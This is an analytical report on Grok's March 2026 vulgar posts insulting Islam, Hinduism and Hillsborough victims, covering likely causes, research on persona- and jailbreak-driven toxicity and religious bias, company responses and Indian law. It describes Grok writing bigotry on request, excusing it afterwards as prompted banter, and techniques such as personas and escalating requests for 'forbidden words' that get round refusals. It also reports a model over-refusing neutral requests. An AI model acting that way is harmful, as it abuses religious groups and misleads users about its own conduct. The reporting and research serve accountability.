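The most convenient explanation for the company is that users provoked the posts. In January 2026, during the scandal over sexualised images, X's safety team warned that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". Tech Policy Press' *Why Musk Is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Fiasco* objects that this treats Grok as a neutral tool and puts all the responsibility on its users.

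Provocation was certainly part of the cause in March. Every report describes requests for vulgarity, and none describes Grok attacking a religion unasked. But xAI had warned in the June 2025 version of its *Terms of Service* that if users type "suggestive or coarse language", Grok may answer with coarse language and crude humour. The company therefore can't treat a coarse request as an unforeseeable attack on its system. Provocation also doesn't explain the Munich post, since Grok seems to have brought up that disaster by itself.

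Permissive instructions would explain why Grok was so willing. The unofficial Grok 4.1 prompt suggests Grok had such instructions, as does one anonymous former employee's claim that Musk was "actively" working to make Grok "more unhinged". *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* (Ha, 2026) reported the claim on 14 February, three weeks before the posts, and credited an interview in The Verge. The explanation is plausible but unproven without the system prompt from March.

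Poor training is another possible explanation, and Grok's refusals are useful evidence about it. On 16 February, Al Bawaba's *Laura Loomer asks Grok to generate AI image of Prophet Muhammad* (2026) reported that Grok had declined to draw the Prophet for Loomer, an American political commentator. Grok replied that the overwhelming majority of Muslims find such images blasphemous and deeply offensive. This refusal came about three weeks before the vulgar posts, so it can't have resulted from a fix made in response to them.

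Grok could therefore accurately describe what offends Muslims, and act on that description, shortly before it insulted their religion. It could also draw the legal distinction when users complained about the Liverpool post, replying that hate speech concerns protected characteristics such as race and religion, as Harris reported. The model had this information but seems to have lacked training that applied it when a user asked for crude text.

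The comparison is limited because Loomer asked for a picture, not vulgarity, and xAI may have separate rules for pictures, as the unofficial prompt suggests. xAI also released Grok 4.20 Beta 2 between her request and the March posts. Still, a ban on drawing Muhammad is about the easiest religious taboo to write into a rule, since the request names him. Racist abuse of Islam is harder to detect because a model has to recognise it from the meaning of the sentence.

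The evidence is also consistent with a general tendency in Grok to do what users ask. In 2025, Mei and colleagues observed users asking Grok to reprimand people who had posted hate speech, and Grok usually did. Since it also writes bigotry on request, Grok appears to have strong training to follow instructions and much weaker training about which ones to refuse.

No filter stopped Grok's finished replies. In March, xAI either had no filter on Grok's output, had one that didn't cover abuse of religions, or had one that failed. Any of these would be hard to reconcile with xAI's 2025 announcement that it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts.

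Some of the vulgar requests got no answer, and Harris suspected a block on certain words. A filter on finished replies would look the same to users, because they would see no reply in either case. Some of the unanswered requests could therefore be a sign of a filter that worked most of the time, and the posts Sky News found could be the ones it missed. But Grok also leaves many ordinary requests unanswered, and Harris doesn't say how many vulgar ones got no reply.

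An outsider could have distinguished between these possibilities that weekend with fairly little effort, by sending ordinary and vulgar requests from the same accounts and comparing how often each kind got a reply. About forty requests of each kind would probably have been enough to show whether vulgarity halved the reply rate. They would have needed xAI's logs to learn whether the block came before or after the model wrote its answer.

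The available evidence suggests that Grok added racism to the vulgar tone users requested because xAI had trained it mainly to refuse requests involving crime. Of the four explanations, the lack of an effective output filter has the most support, since the posts appeared. It is also the one xAI could have fixed without knowing which of the others was true.

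## What tests show about insults and religious bias in chatbots

Researchers had been measuring for years before the March posts how readily chatbots insult people. Their experiments show what kinds of request make a model abusive and how unevenly models can treat religions. Only a few of the experiments included Grok, and none repeated the requests about Islam and Hinduism, which nobody has published.

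### Asking for a tone or a character

In *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues ran an early test of personas, the characters a chatbot can play. In March 2023 they gave gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, 90 personas, including dictators, journalists and "a bad person". They asked each persona for remarks about more than 120 subjects, including five religions, and collected 324,450 answers. Google's Perspective program scored the answers for toxicity from 0 to 1.

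When asked to say something negative, ChatGPT without a persona answered only 13% of the time, and its toxicity averaged 0.11. When assigned the persona of "a bad person", it answered 96% of the time, and its toxicity averaged 0.62. The researchers kept only the most toxic of every five answers, which raised the scores, but they did this for every persona.

The wording of the request made less difference. The average score was 0.17 for neutral requests and 0.32 for requests that openly asked for something toxic. ChatGPT refused almost half of the latter, possibly because asking openly triggered refusals that using a persona avoided.

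A request for vulgarity falls somewhere in between, since it sets a manner of speaking without naming a character or a harm. Deshpande and colleagues also put their personas in the system prompt, which X users can't edit, and the model they tested was three years old by March 2026. Their experiment shows that a manner of speaking can undo a chatbot's refusals, but not how easily it would undo Grok's.

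Later research mostly found the same effect in other models. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) found that certain combinations of a persona and a social group made answers more than 40 times as toxic as the model's default. A multiple that large can come from a default close to zero, so the answers may have been less extreme than it suggests. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with personas answered more unsafe requests than models without them in every category except discrimination. If Grok behaved the same way, a crude persona alone would not explain racist posts. The difference between models with and without personas also shrank as conversations went on, but a single request for a roast comes at the start, when the difference was largest.

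Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, compared plain requests with jailbreaks, which are texts written to make a model ignore its safety training. They sent nine models positive, neutral and negative requests about 34 identity groups. About 13% of the 5,508 outputs from plain requests were hateful, compared with 39% of the 11,016 outputs from jailbreaks. No report on the March posts mentions a jailbreak, so the 13% figure is more relevant, although half of the requests behind it were positive or neutral.

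Mistral-Instruct, a small French model, produced 1,253 hateful texts in 1,836 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS produced none. GPT-4 had produced 312 in the original experiment, but a later release produced none in this one. A company can therefore train a model to refuse hateful requests, even when users try well-known jailbreaks.

That caution seems to have led GPT-5-nano to refuse neutral and positive requests too. It declined 1,521 of its 1,836 requests. Only half of the 1,836 were negative, so it declined at least 603 neutral or positive ones, though many of these came inside a jailbreak. The counts are also approximate because another model, GPT-5-mini, did the labelling. In a check of 900 texts, it disagreed with human readers on 12.4%, most often by calling harmless text hateful.

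Requests for fiction and comedy can remain a weak point even after a company has worked on refusals. In its report on *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google wrote that the remaining violations came mainly from explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly for creative purposes such as historical fiction. Google judged nearly all of the cases it reviewed to be false alarms or not egregious. A roast is also a creative request, and a model may treat the abuse in it as part of the genre.

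Migliarini and colleagues found that personas and users' own swearing also drew toxic replies from Grok on X. Their software classed 150 of the flagged replies as obscene and 63 as insults. They collected only replies Grok had posted, not requests it ignored, so their data can show how users got toxic replies but not how often the same approach failed.

### Muslims in GPT-3 and ChatGPT

*Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021) tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model that continued whatever text it received. The researchers gave it the opening of a sentence in which two Muslims walk into an unnamed place, with no request for abuse. Of 100 continuations, 66 were violent. When they replaced "Muslims" with "Christians", about 15 were.

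A continuation counted as violent if it contained any word from a list that included "shot". One continuation printed in the paper has two Muslims ordering shots of vodka, which would count as violent under that rule. The same list applied to every religion, so it probably inflates the totals more than the differences between religions. In a separate test, GPT-3 completed an analogy about Muslims with a word for terrorism 23% of the time. It didn't link any other religious group to a single stereotype that often.

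Adding a sentence of praise for Muslims reduced the share of violent continuations to 20% with the six most effective adjectives, still more than for Christians. Words such as "hard-working" and "luxurious" worked better than peaceful adjectives because they moved the story on to another subject.

OpenAI later trained a version called InstructGPT to follow instructions and produce less biased text. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, repeated the experiment on it and found few violent continuations and only a weak bias against Muslims. But when they replaced the word "Muslims" with common Muslim names, violent continuations became several times more common. ChatGPT, which came later, showed a much stronger bias with either kind of prompt.

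These results show that a model can avoid an association when a prompt names a religion but still make it when the prompt only hints at one, so a filter on Grok that looks for the word "Islam" would miss many cases. They also show that a company can reduce a bias in one version and bring it back in the next, so a test of Grok 4 may not describe Grok 4.20.

Neither experiment shows how a model responds when a user asks for an insult. Neutral prompts reveal which associations a model makes on its own. A request for abuse also tests whether the model will refuse, which GPT-3 had hardly been trained to do.

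### Hindus, Muslims and the language of the request

Most early work on religious bias was in English and had little to do with India. In recent tests from South Asia, the religion that fared worse depended on the language and on what the researchers counted as bias.

*Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025) found higher bias scores for Hindu identities than for Muslim ones in texts that models wrote in South Asian languages, the reverse of earlier results in English. The gap was widest in to-do lists in Indo-Aryan languages, which include Hindi and Urdu. The scores came from a list of words linked to local stereotypes, and the paper partly attributes the result to the association of Hindu women with housework. Linking Muslims with terrorism is a much more hostile stereotype, and an average score can hide that difference.

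The stereotypes also differ between religions. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) describes a test set covering six religions and 136 caste groups. In one example, a model added Hindus to a sentence about vigilante violence over cows. In another, the output described the suspect in an attack as Muslim and mentioned extremist networks. Both outputs attribute violence to a religious group, but the accusations differ, so comparing how often each religion gets a bad answer misses much of what the stereotypes contain.

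Several research groups have checked whether models do worse in Indian languages than in English:

- *BharatBBQ* (2025) contains more than 392,000 question items in eight languages, Hindi among them. Some give too little information to identify who did something, so the right answer is "unknown", and a biased model picks a group anyway. Five families of openly available models were significantly more biased in the Indian languages.
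- *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) also reports less bias in English, from 13,716 scores across six open models. Its averages hardly support that. English scored 1.40 and Hindi 1.41, while Hinglish, a mixture of the two, scored only 1.30.
- IndiBias, a test of ten models in English and Hindi, found no consistent advantage for either language, according to the summary in *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026). It did find measurable stereotypes about religion and caste in both.
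- *PakBBQ* (2025) compared English with Urdu. DeepSeek and Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 Lite did particularly badly on questions about religion in Urdu. In English, GPT-4.1's accuracy dropped noticeably on the same subject.

These results suggest that models are often less reliable in Hindi and Urdu, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the test. The tests measured stereotypes in answers to questions, not abuse on request, and none of these figures is for Grok. xAI ran its own refusal tests on Grok 4.20 but left out Hindi.

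When Becker and colleagues asked nine models for hateful text, religion had the highest share of hateful outputs of any identity category, and disability and sexuality had the lowest. The range across identity groups was fairly narrow, from about 38% to 53% after the researchers removed refusals. Grok was not among the models tested.

### Grok against other chatbots

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, compared Grok with five competitors between August and October 2025. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes more than 25,000 chats on anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist and extremist ideas. The chats included survey questions, long conversations, and requests to summarise documents or interpret images. Human and AI evaluators assessed the answers.

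Grok came last in the ADL index, as Tom's Guide reported in *Elon Musk's Grok just ranked worst among AI chatbots*. Particle.news' news digest *ADL Index Ranks Claude Best at Countering Antisemitism* lists the scores out of 100: Claude 80, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21.

This large gap existed only months before the vulgar roasts, but the ADL was scoring how well models recognised and countered hateful ideas. A chatbot would lose marks for summarising an antisemitic document without objecting, so Grok could have scored 21 without writing any insults. The ADL also modelled its prompts on those of average users, not people trying to get abusive replies. People who disagree with the ADL about when criticism of Zionism becomes bias might also score some answers differently.

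*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested requests more like those made in March. The researchers asked five models, including Grok 4, for jokes about 33 identities, among them Hindus and Muslims. Half of their 80 request templates were openly malicious and half were friendly. Most versions also named the identity of the person telling the joke. They used GPT-4o to classify whether each model had complied, and a human annotator agreed with its classifications on 97% of a sample.

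The researchers then swapped the teller and the target of the jokes. For jokes between Jews and atheists, the swap changed the refusal rate by 31.3 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 25 for DeepSeek-Reasoner and only 3.8 for Grok. For jokes between poor and wealthy people, the change was 67.5 points for Claude and again 3.8 for Grok. Race was the exception for Grok, which refused jokes by White people about Black people 25 points more often than the reverse. This means it refused at least 20 of those 80 requests.

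So Grok 4 had some training to refuse jokes about a group, and it seems to have applied this most clearly to one kind of racism. Naming a Hindu teller reduced its refusals of jokes about Hindus by seven, so it must have refused at least seven of the 80 requests that named no teller. The corresponding minimum for Claude is 32. Because both figures are minimums, the true difference could be larger or smaller.

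Naming a Hindu as the teller of a joke about Muslims, or a Muslim as the teller of a joke about Hindus, made no statistically significant difference to how often any of the five models refused. Any Hindu or Muslim users who used Grok against each other in March would probably have gained little by telling it their religion.

Kim and colleagues tested the July 2025 version of Grok 4 with a system prompt that contained only an instruction to be a helpful assistant. Their results therefore describe the model without the instructions it gets on X or the threads it replies to there.

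*CAREBench* (2026) tested a later version of Grok, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, on child safety. It gave unacceptable answers to 33.1% of prompts, slightly fewer than the 33.6% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. But Grok's failures were more severe, averaging 3.96 on a scale that went up to 5, against 3.18 for Kimi. Grok also gave 11 of the 13 answers that all three judges rated as severe as possible. Child safety is a very different subject from religion, but the pattern would fit the March posts, which drew attention for how far Grok went once it had agreed to a request.

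The tests that included Grok differ from the March episode in several ways:

| Test | Version of Grok | Public replies on X? | Did the prompts ask for abuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migliarini and colleagues | Those in use from March to October 2025 | Yes | Some did |
| ADL | Available from August to October 2025 | No | No, they imitated average users |
| Kim and colleagues | Grok 4 | No | Half asked for malicious jokes |
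| *CAREBench* | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | No | No, they concerned child safety |

The only test of Grok's public replies included no other chatbots, and the three tests that compared Grok with other chatbots took place away from X. The tests make it likely that Grok was more permissive than most of its competitors before March, but they can't show how much of that came from the model and how much from its instructions on X.

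### Equal insults

Grok insulted both Islam and Hinduism, and swapping the teller and target of a joke changed its refusals less than those of other models. A defender could argue that Grok may treat everyone alike.

Small differences in refusal rates don't show that a chatbot treats religions equally. Kim and colleagues subtracted one refusal rate from another, so a model scores zero whether it refuses every malicious joke or writes them all. Refusal rates also don't measure the content of the jokes. Without refusing any requests, a chatbot could write 50 jokes about one religion that make fun of a fasting rule and 50 about another that call believers murderers. Its refusal rates would be equal, even though it treated the two groups very differently.

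Grok was also less even-handed in another part of the same study. This time, the researchers showed identical jokes to Grok 4 Fast and four other models and asked whether the teller meant harm. When the jokes were about a third group, Grok rated White people speaking to Black listeners as more malicious than Black people speaking to White listeners. The difference was 0.796 on a scale from −2 to 2, the largest of the five models. A version of Grok that rarely refused users might still have made uneven assumptions about them.

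Insulting both religions equally would still do harm, since insulting one does nothing to help followers of the other. Equal insults may also have unequal effects. Hindus are a large majority in India, where Muslims are a minority, and a small minority in Pakistan, where nearly everyone is Muslim. People in both countries can read the same crude post on X, and it can be a joke about the powerful in one country while adding to hostility toward a minority in the other.

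Equal treatment still matters. Kim and colleagues found that the four models other than Grok refused, on average, 73% of jokes by Christians about Muslims but 60% of jokes by Muslims about Christians. Christians could fairly object to that difference, at least where the request was malicious. The researchers recommend refusing malicious jokes in both directions and allowing harmless ones in both. Letting a chatbot insult everyone would also remove the difference, but it would take protection away from Muslims without giving Christians any more.

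## How X, xAI and Musk responded

The posts Sky News flagged to X were gone by the time Harris published his article on 8 March. He noted that X had announced no change to how Grok handles requests to be "vulgar". Elliott wrote in LBC's version of the story that "many" of the hateful posts had gone, but gave no count.

Harris said in his video, but not in his article, that X's safety teams were urgently investigating. The Reuters story that ARY News carried does not name anyone at X as its source.

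### Fernández's answer to Parliament

X gave its first on-the-record answer the next day, Monday 9 March, when the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee questioned X, Meta and TikTok about foreign disinformation. Emily Thornberry, who chairs the committee, asked Wifredo Fernández, X's head of government affairs for the Americas, about "the most appalling and offensive messages to Hillsborough victims".

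According to the official transcript, the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Fernández replied in two sentences. He said that he understood there had been "some unacceptable generated responses", that X had "actioned those posts in accordance with our policies", and that engineering teams were investigating to make sure it did not happen again. Thornberry then moved on to the National Security Act.

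Fernández confirmed the investigation, for which Harris had until then been the only source. He also implied that the posts had broken X's rules. But he was answering a question about Hillsborough, and nobody had asked him about the posts on Islam and Hinduism. *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough* (Carroll, 2026) described those posts shortly before quoting him, so readers could easily assume he meant them too. No company statement discussed here mentions either religion.

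"Actioned" is also vaguer than "deleted". Fernández later said X could remove a post, suspend an account, restrict who sees a post, or add a label or warning. At the same hearing, he used "actioned" about Iran-based accounts posing as Scottish nationalists, and did not have a figure for how many X had dealt with.

Just before Thornberry's question, another MP, Edward Morello, had raised the sexualised images of women and children. Fernández made much the same promise then, replying that X had introduced "a whole host of measures" to prevent a repeat. His statement "We agree that it was unacceptable", which Carroll also quotes, was about those images.

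Fernández appeared before a second committee, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, on 24 March, fifteen days after telling MPs about the investigation. The committee's transcript, *Oral evidence* (2026), contains 125 questions to X, Meta, TikTok and Google. None was about the vulgar posts, and Fernández did not bring them up.

### The letter of 24 April

In *Follow-ups from March Committee hearing*, Fernández (2026) answered the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's remaining questions, including one about what stops people from using Grok against women and girls. He explained which rules apply to Grok but did not mention the March posts. The committee's *Correspondence from X* (2026) gives the publication date of his answers as 17 June, so the public could not read them for almost two months.

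According to Fernández, the X Rules apply to posts by "xAI's @Grok account" as they do to posts by people, and penalties can include suspension. xAI had frozen the account in July 2025 after its antisemitic posts. Grok was still writing vulgar roasts in March 2026, the day after Fernández testified.

The rule on hateful conduct, as he summarised it, forbids "directly attacking other people" on the basis of protected characteristics. It protects people, not doctrines, so it might allow a crude joke about a Hindu god but would not allow racist abuse of Hindus. Without the text of the March posts, outsiders can't tell whether X removed them for breaking this rule or only because a broadcaster had complained.

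The rules also don't make clear whether the users who requested the posts broke them. They forbid harassing others or "encouraging other people to do so", but asking a chatbot to write abuse isn't obviously encouraging another person.

Fernández described Grok's safeguards secondhand, writing that "X understands" what xAI has put in place, although both companies belonged to SpaceX. He listed refusal training, a system prompt and filters, which he said check "user inputs or model outputs" when a request falls into certain risk categories. xAI's safety documents for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 describe filters only on what users send, so his statement is some evidence that xAI can also check what Grok writes. But he did not name the categories, and his use of "or" makes it unclear whether xAI checks both.

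He also wrote that the system prompt tells Grok to decline requests that show an intent to cause serious harm. That instruction, like xAI's refusal training, would not rule out a rude joke about a religion.

### Musk's "truth" post and his promotion of roasts

On 7 March, before the government's condemnation, Musk posted: "Only Grok speaks the truth. Only truthful AI is safe." Harris ended his 8 March article with the post, right after the condemnation, which makes it look like a reply. He wrote that Musk had posted it "yesterday", and Nspirement, a commentary site, also dates it to 7 March. Local radio stations republished Harris's article, at least one of them without its date, so a reader could easily misdate the post.

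Musk therefore posted it before Sky News published its analysis. The wording fits an advertisement better than a reaction to complaints on X that Saturday, though he might have been reacting to them. Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, reported on 2 March that Musk and other users had spent the past week comparing Grok's answers favourably with those of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Musk had also called Grok 4.20 "BASED", slang for being unashamed of opinions that others find offensive. None of the coverage discussed here quotes him on the football or religious posts.

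There is much better evidence that he promoted vulgar roasts in general. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Urges You To Use Grok Unhinge Mode These Holidays* describes the clip about party roasts, which a pro-Musk account shared on 26 December 2025. In the clip, Musk also explains how to make a roast worse by repeatedly asking for more vulgarity and for "forbidden words". He later posted that anyone who had not tried the Unhinged voice mode was "missing out".

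That mode is an adults-only setting that users have to switch on in the Grok app. Nobody has reported a similar setting for Grok's public replies on X. Musk didn't tell anyone to insult a religion in public, and nobody has shown that the users who did so in March had seen the clip. But he had taught a large audience to keep pushing Grok towards cruder language.

Asked about Musk's support for a British political party, Fernández told the science committee that Musk posts "individually" and that this does not necessarily reflect how X operates. Kit Malthouse, a Conservative MP, then asked whether Musk was directly involved in producing X's policies. "Yes, as any leader of a company would be," Fernández replied. Musk's posts may well be personal, but he also has the final say over X's rules, so staff would have good reason to hesitate before blocking something he enjoys.

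### Grok's replies about its own conduct

X and xAI did not respond to Reuters, but Grok replied to angry users. It argued that hate-speech law does not protect football fans. It also mentioned that fans had been prosecuted for chants mocking the Hillsborough disaster, but called its own post "an AI's prompted, exaggerated response" to a request for "vulgar football banter". Grok's definition of hate speech covered race and religion, so racist abuse of Hindus or Muslims would come much closer to meeting it than the football post.

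These replies were not company statements. Grok generates them like any other reply, and no employee has to approve them. It could probably have produced either an apology or a defence, depending on what a user asked for.

Some of what Grok writes about itself can still be accurate. If the original request is in the thread, Grok can correctly report that a user asked for vulgarity. But it can't look up why its training allowed it to comply, and it can't see the engineers' findings unless they are in its instructions or on a page it can search.

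Grok's replies could also differ widely from the company's position. Grok had excused the Hillsborough post as banter, and a day later Fernández testified that such responses were unacceptable. Not every Grok reply is therefore a statement of company policy, although xAI may still be legally responsible for what its chatbot publishes.

Journalists can easily confuse Grok's generated replies with company statements. IBTimes UK quotes a March 2025 post in which @grok explains how to switch on Unhinged mode, and attributes part of it to "the company". The post is worded like an ordinary Grok reply.

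### What changed afterwards

After the two earlier scandals, xAI or X named at least one specific change. It did not do so for the vulgar roasts:

| Episode | Change the company named | Action on accounts or users |
|---|---|---|
| Antisemitic posts, July 2025 | xAI removed old code containing three lines of instructions | xAI froze Grok's reply account |
| Sexualised images, January 2026 | xAI restricted image editing; X later said the undressing function was off worldwide | X warned users, and xAI sued one in July |
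| Vulgar roasts, March 2026 | None | X removed posts; no known action against users |

Masnick and Bode, in *Stories filed under*, a page of the technology blog Techdirt, write that xAI sued a user over child sexual abuse material made with Grok, while facing lawsuits over such images itself. They add that police had arrested several people for making such material, in some cases after reports from X. The lawsuit shows that the company will pursue people who misuse Grok when the law is clearly on its side. Most crude insults are legal in the United States, so X had no comparable case against the users who asked for roasts. Punishing them would also have been awkward because Musk recommends asking for roasts.

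By early December 2026, nine months after Fernández mentioned the investigation, no findings from it had become public. X had not announced any new rule about asking Grok to write abusive posts. xAI may have changed Grok's instructions without publishing the change.

Harris had suspected a block on certain words, but on 10 March Grok roasted the Swiss minister Karin Keller-Sutter in obscene language and then, according to Reuters, asked whether the user wanted something more extreme. The request was in German, so a block on English words might have missed it. Engineers had also had only one day to find and fix a fault.

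Musk's August request about Billie Eilish is a better test of whether any block lasted. He used the English word "vulgar" and Grok complied, PinkNews reported. If X had blocked the word in March, it had lifted the block by then or exempted Musk. But a mild roast of one person doesn't show whether Grok would still have written racist abuse about a religion, and no one has published a test repeating that request.

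### Deleting posts and preventing them

Deleting a post leaves the model, its instructions and its filters unchanged, so the next user who makes the same request may get a new insult. Ars Technica wrote in April that X usually removes unlawful posts once someone reports them, but that its moderation was not always consistent.

Other platforms check more before publication. Alistair Law of TikTok told the science committee that automated tools scan every video on upload. When Freddie van Mierlo, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked whether the other companies did the same, Fernández said it depended on what X was filtering for. He gave the example of child abuse images, which X compares with a database of known material. That method can't detect insults that Grok has just written.

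X has other tools that might catch such posts. In his letter, Fernández described machine-learning and language models that estimate how likely a post is to break the rules. X acts automatically on high scores and sends less certain cases to human reviewers. Checking Grok's replies with these models before publication would involve only one account, which X's sister company controls. It would also hold back some harmless replies, for example when a user asks Grok to explain a slur, but that seems a minor drawback for a company that already leaves many requests unanswered.

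On 24 March, Fernández was asked what X would do differently and offered users more control over the topics in their feeds. Users could turn off politics, for example, but this would not change the replies Grok writes.

### Reported posts that stayed online

If X relies on people to report abuse, its safeguards depend on how it responds to those reports. On 15 June, the British Asian magazine DESIblitz published *X accused of Ignoring Racist Posts despite User Reports* (Manga, 2026), which covered research that found dozens of racist posts still online after someone had reported them through X's own system. Two days later, the science committee published Fernández's letter about how X handles such reports.

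Without the total number of posts reported, the "dozens" left up can't be converted into a failure rate. Fifty would be most of sixty reported posts but only 1% of five thousand. Moderators may also have judged some of the posts to be within the rules. The finding concerns racist posts on X in general, so it doesn't show how many of Grok's posts about Islam and Hinduism stayed up. It does show that a report from an ordinary user did not guarantee removal.

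The known complaints in March came from a national broadcaster and two of England's biggest football clubs. A Hindu or Muslim who saw one of the posts could only use the reporting button, and even members of Parliament had struggled to reach anyone at X. Thornberry told Fernández that the only representative her committee had found in Britain was on maternity leave. She said another contact seemed to be a robot, and Fernández replied that it was an email address.

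Fernández pointed out in his letter that users can turn off replies to a post or limit who may reply, even after publishing it. A Hindu or Muslim user could do this to stop strangers from tagging Grok underneath, but would also block friendly replies. People could still ask Grok for the same abuse in other threads.

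## Reactions and the law in India

The posts seem to have drawn little reaction in India, which is home to most of the world's Hindus and one of its largest Muslim populations. LatestLY published its report at 9:39 p.m. Indian time on 8 March, about an hour and a half after the time printed on Harris's article, but the only officials it cited were British. The next day, Business Today compared the episode with a Google image generator that had drawn Black Vikings and Asian Nazi soldiers in 2024, but it didn't mention Indian law or quote an Indian official.

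No IT ministry notice, police case, court petition or statement by a political party about these posts has come to light in India, in English or Hindi. The Indian coverage quotes no Hindu or Muslim organisation, though a statement by one could easily have gone unreported, as could a complaint at a local police station or a private call from the ministry to X.

Indian users notice what Grok writes about religion when they can see it. In July 2025, Grok told a user that if it were human it would have chosen Sanatan Dharma, a name many Hindus use for their religion. ThePrint's *Grok chooses Sanatan Dharma* reports that Hindu and right-wing pages welcomed the answer, which some called *ghar wapsi*, or homecoming, a term for conversion to Hinduism. That reply circulated as a screenshot. In March 2026, Indian newspapers had only one sentence from Sky News and none of the posts' text to show their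 readers, which may mostly explain the silence.

On 18 March, X told several people who had posted criticism of the Indian government that it was withholding their accounts in India under a government order, according to *Anti-establishment X accounts ‘withheld’ in India as takedowns spread* (2026).

### The Hindi abuse of March 2025

The IT ministry had first looked into Grok's language a year earlier, within two weeks of the chatbot's first public replies on X. A user called Toka asked Grok to list their "10 best mutuals" (users who follow and engage with each other). Grok was slow to answer, so Toka swore at it. Grok then produced the list along with misogynistic insults in Hindi. BBC's *Why Elon Musk's Grok is kicking up a storm in India* reports that Grok's response drew two million views and that other users began provoking it too.

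On 19 March 2025, ministry sources said they were "in touch" with X to find out why Grok was using abusive Hindi slang, according to The Week's *IT Ministry examining issue of Grok using Hindi slang abuses* (2025). The ministry also asked what data xAI had used to train Grok, as Telangana Today's *Centre seeks reply from X over its chatbot Grok’s controversial responses* (2025) reported. But it sent no formal notice at the time. Agrawal (2025), in *Govt 'in touch with' X over Grok's responses*, wrote that officials were still trying to work out whether the user who entered the prompt, the company that made the model, or the platform that hosted it was liable.

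According to The Wire, which drew on several Indian newspapers, one official complained that the user's prompt was not always visible beside Grok's reply. Another said the ministry was "examining if any law has been violated". The government had told X that it might act against both the platform and the users asking the questions, but it had set no deadline and cited no particular legal provision.

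Grok was also giving unflattering answers about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Clarion India's *AI’s Grok Under Govt Scanner After X Users Ask Questions* reported that Supriya Shrinate, a spokesperson for the opposition Congress party, accused the government of threatening X because Grok had stated facts. Officials said they objected mainly to the profanity. They may have meant it, but a formal notice would have been hard to separate from the political answers, especially as X was already suing the government over its powers to remove posts.

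### The notice of January 2026

In late December 2025, X introduced a button for altering images with Grok. Users began using Grok to remove clothing from photographs of real people without their consent, and Grok published the results. The Wire (2026) mentions dozens of documented cases. Fortune (2026) reported that the victims included women and children and that governments in several countries protested.

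The IT ministry summoned senior executives from X's India team on the last working day of the year, according to Storyboard18's *India issues formal notice to X over alleged misuse of Grok AI* (2026). On 1 January Priyanka Chaturvedi, an opposition MP, wrote to the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw. She blamed men who used fake accounts to post women's photographs and prompt Grok to sexualise them, and also blamed Grok for "adhering to such requests".

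The next day, the ministry sent X a formal notice, which The Tribune's *MeitY writes to X over "misuse of Grok AI" for obscene content* quotes at length. The ministry told X to review how Grok processes prompts and generates text and images, to suspend or otherwise punish users who broke the rules, and to remove unlawful material without delay. X had 72 hours to report what it had done. If it failed to meet its obligations, it would lose its safe harbour, the legal protection platforms have for what their users post.

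X got two more days to reply and did so on 7 January. Government sources called the reply "detailed, but not adequate", according to Outlook Business' *Govt Asks X For Dore details, Specific Action Taken*. X had blocked the content the government flagged and promised to act against accounts that prompted Grok for such images. Officials wanted to know what would change in Grok itself and sent a second notice, as Outlook Business' *Grok Content Concerns* reported.

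By 11 January, Hindi news outlets were reporting that X had admitted its mistake and deleted more than 600 accounts, according to headlines collected in OECD's *X Removes Obscene AI-Generated Content After Government Warning* (2026). Sinha (2026), in *India Cautiously Locks Horns with X Over Grok ‘Undressing’ Controversy*, attributes the report of this admission to officials who spoke to the newspaper Deccan Herald, so it is the government's account of a private exchange and is less firmly established than the headlines suggest.

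### Why the images drew a notice and the swearing did not

The ministry had a much easier legal case in January. Section 67 of the Information Technology Act, or IT Act, punishes publishing obscene material online, and a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the publisher meant to offend anyone. But in 2024, in a case about the web series *College Romance*, India's Supreme Court held that profanity is not obscene in itself. Officials therefore had good reason when they wondered in March 2025 whether Grok had broken any law.

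The images also had identifiable victims. Under the IT Rules, India's regulations for online platforms, X then had to remove sexual content within 24 hours of a complaint from the person depicted, a limit the government cut to two hours in February 2026. Someone shocked by Hindi swear words has no comparable claim.

The ministry may also have tried informal contact first on both occasions. In January it sent the notice only after it had summoned X's executives and the misuse had continued. Officials would have had no need to escalate in March 2025 if X had satisfied them in private talks, but none of the reports gives the outcome of those talks.

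On most of these points, the posts of March 2026 look more like the swearing than the images. They attacked two religions rather than a named Indian, and no Indian MP is known to have complained. The posts Sky News had flagged were gone by the time the news reached India. The posts may well have been more serious legally than the swearing, because Indian criminal law has provisions on insulting religion, but someone would have had to save them and report them to the authorities.

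Another possible reason for caution is the Trump administration's opposition to foreign regulation of American technology companies, which Sinha thinks made India's tone towards X more measured than in the past. This could have discouraged a new dispute in March, but it can only be part of the answer because it did not prevent two notices in January.

The ministry could have acted in March without writing a new notice. In a January letter, nine weeks before Sky News reported the vulgar roasts, it had told X to stop hosting anything "vulgar" and to make sure that Grok did not generate "otherwise unlawful content in any form", expressly including text. Judging by the rest of the letter, officials clearly had sexual material in mind, but their instructions were broad enough to cover racist abuse of a religion if that abuse was illegal.

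### Insulting a religion under the criminal code

India's criminal code, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita (BNS), replaced the colonial-era penal code in July 2024. Three of its sections could apply to a post that insults a religion:

| Section | What it punishes | Intent required | Longest usual prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
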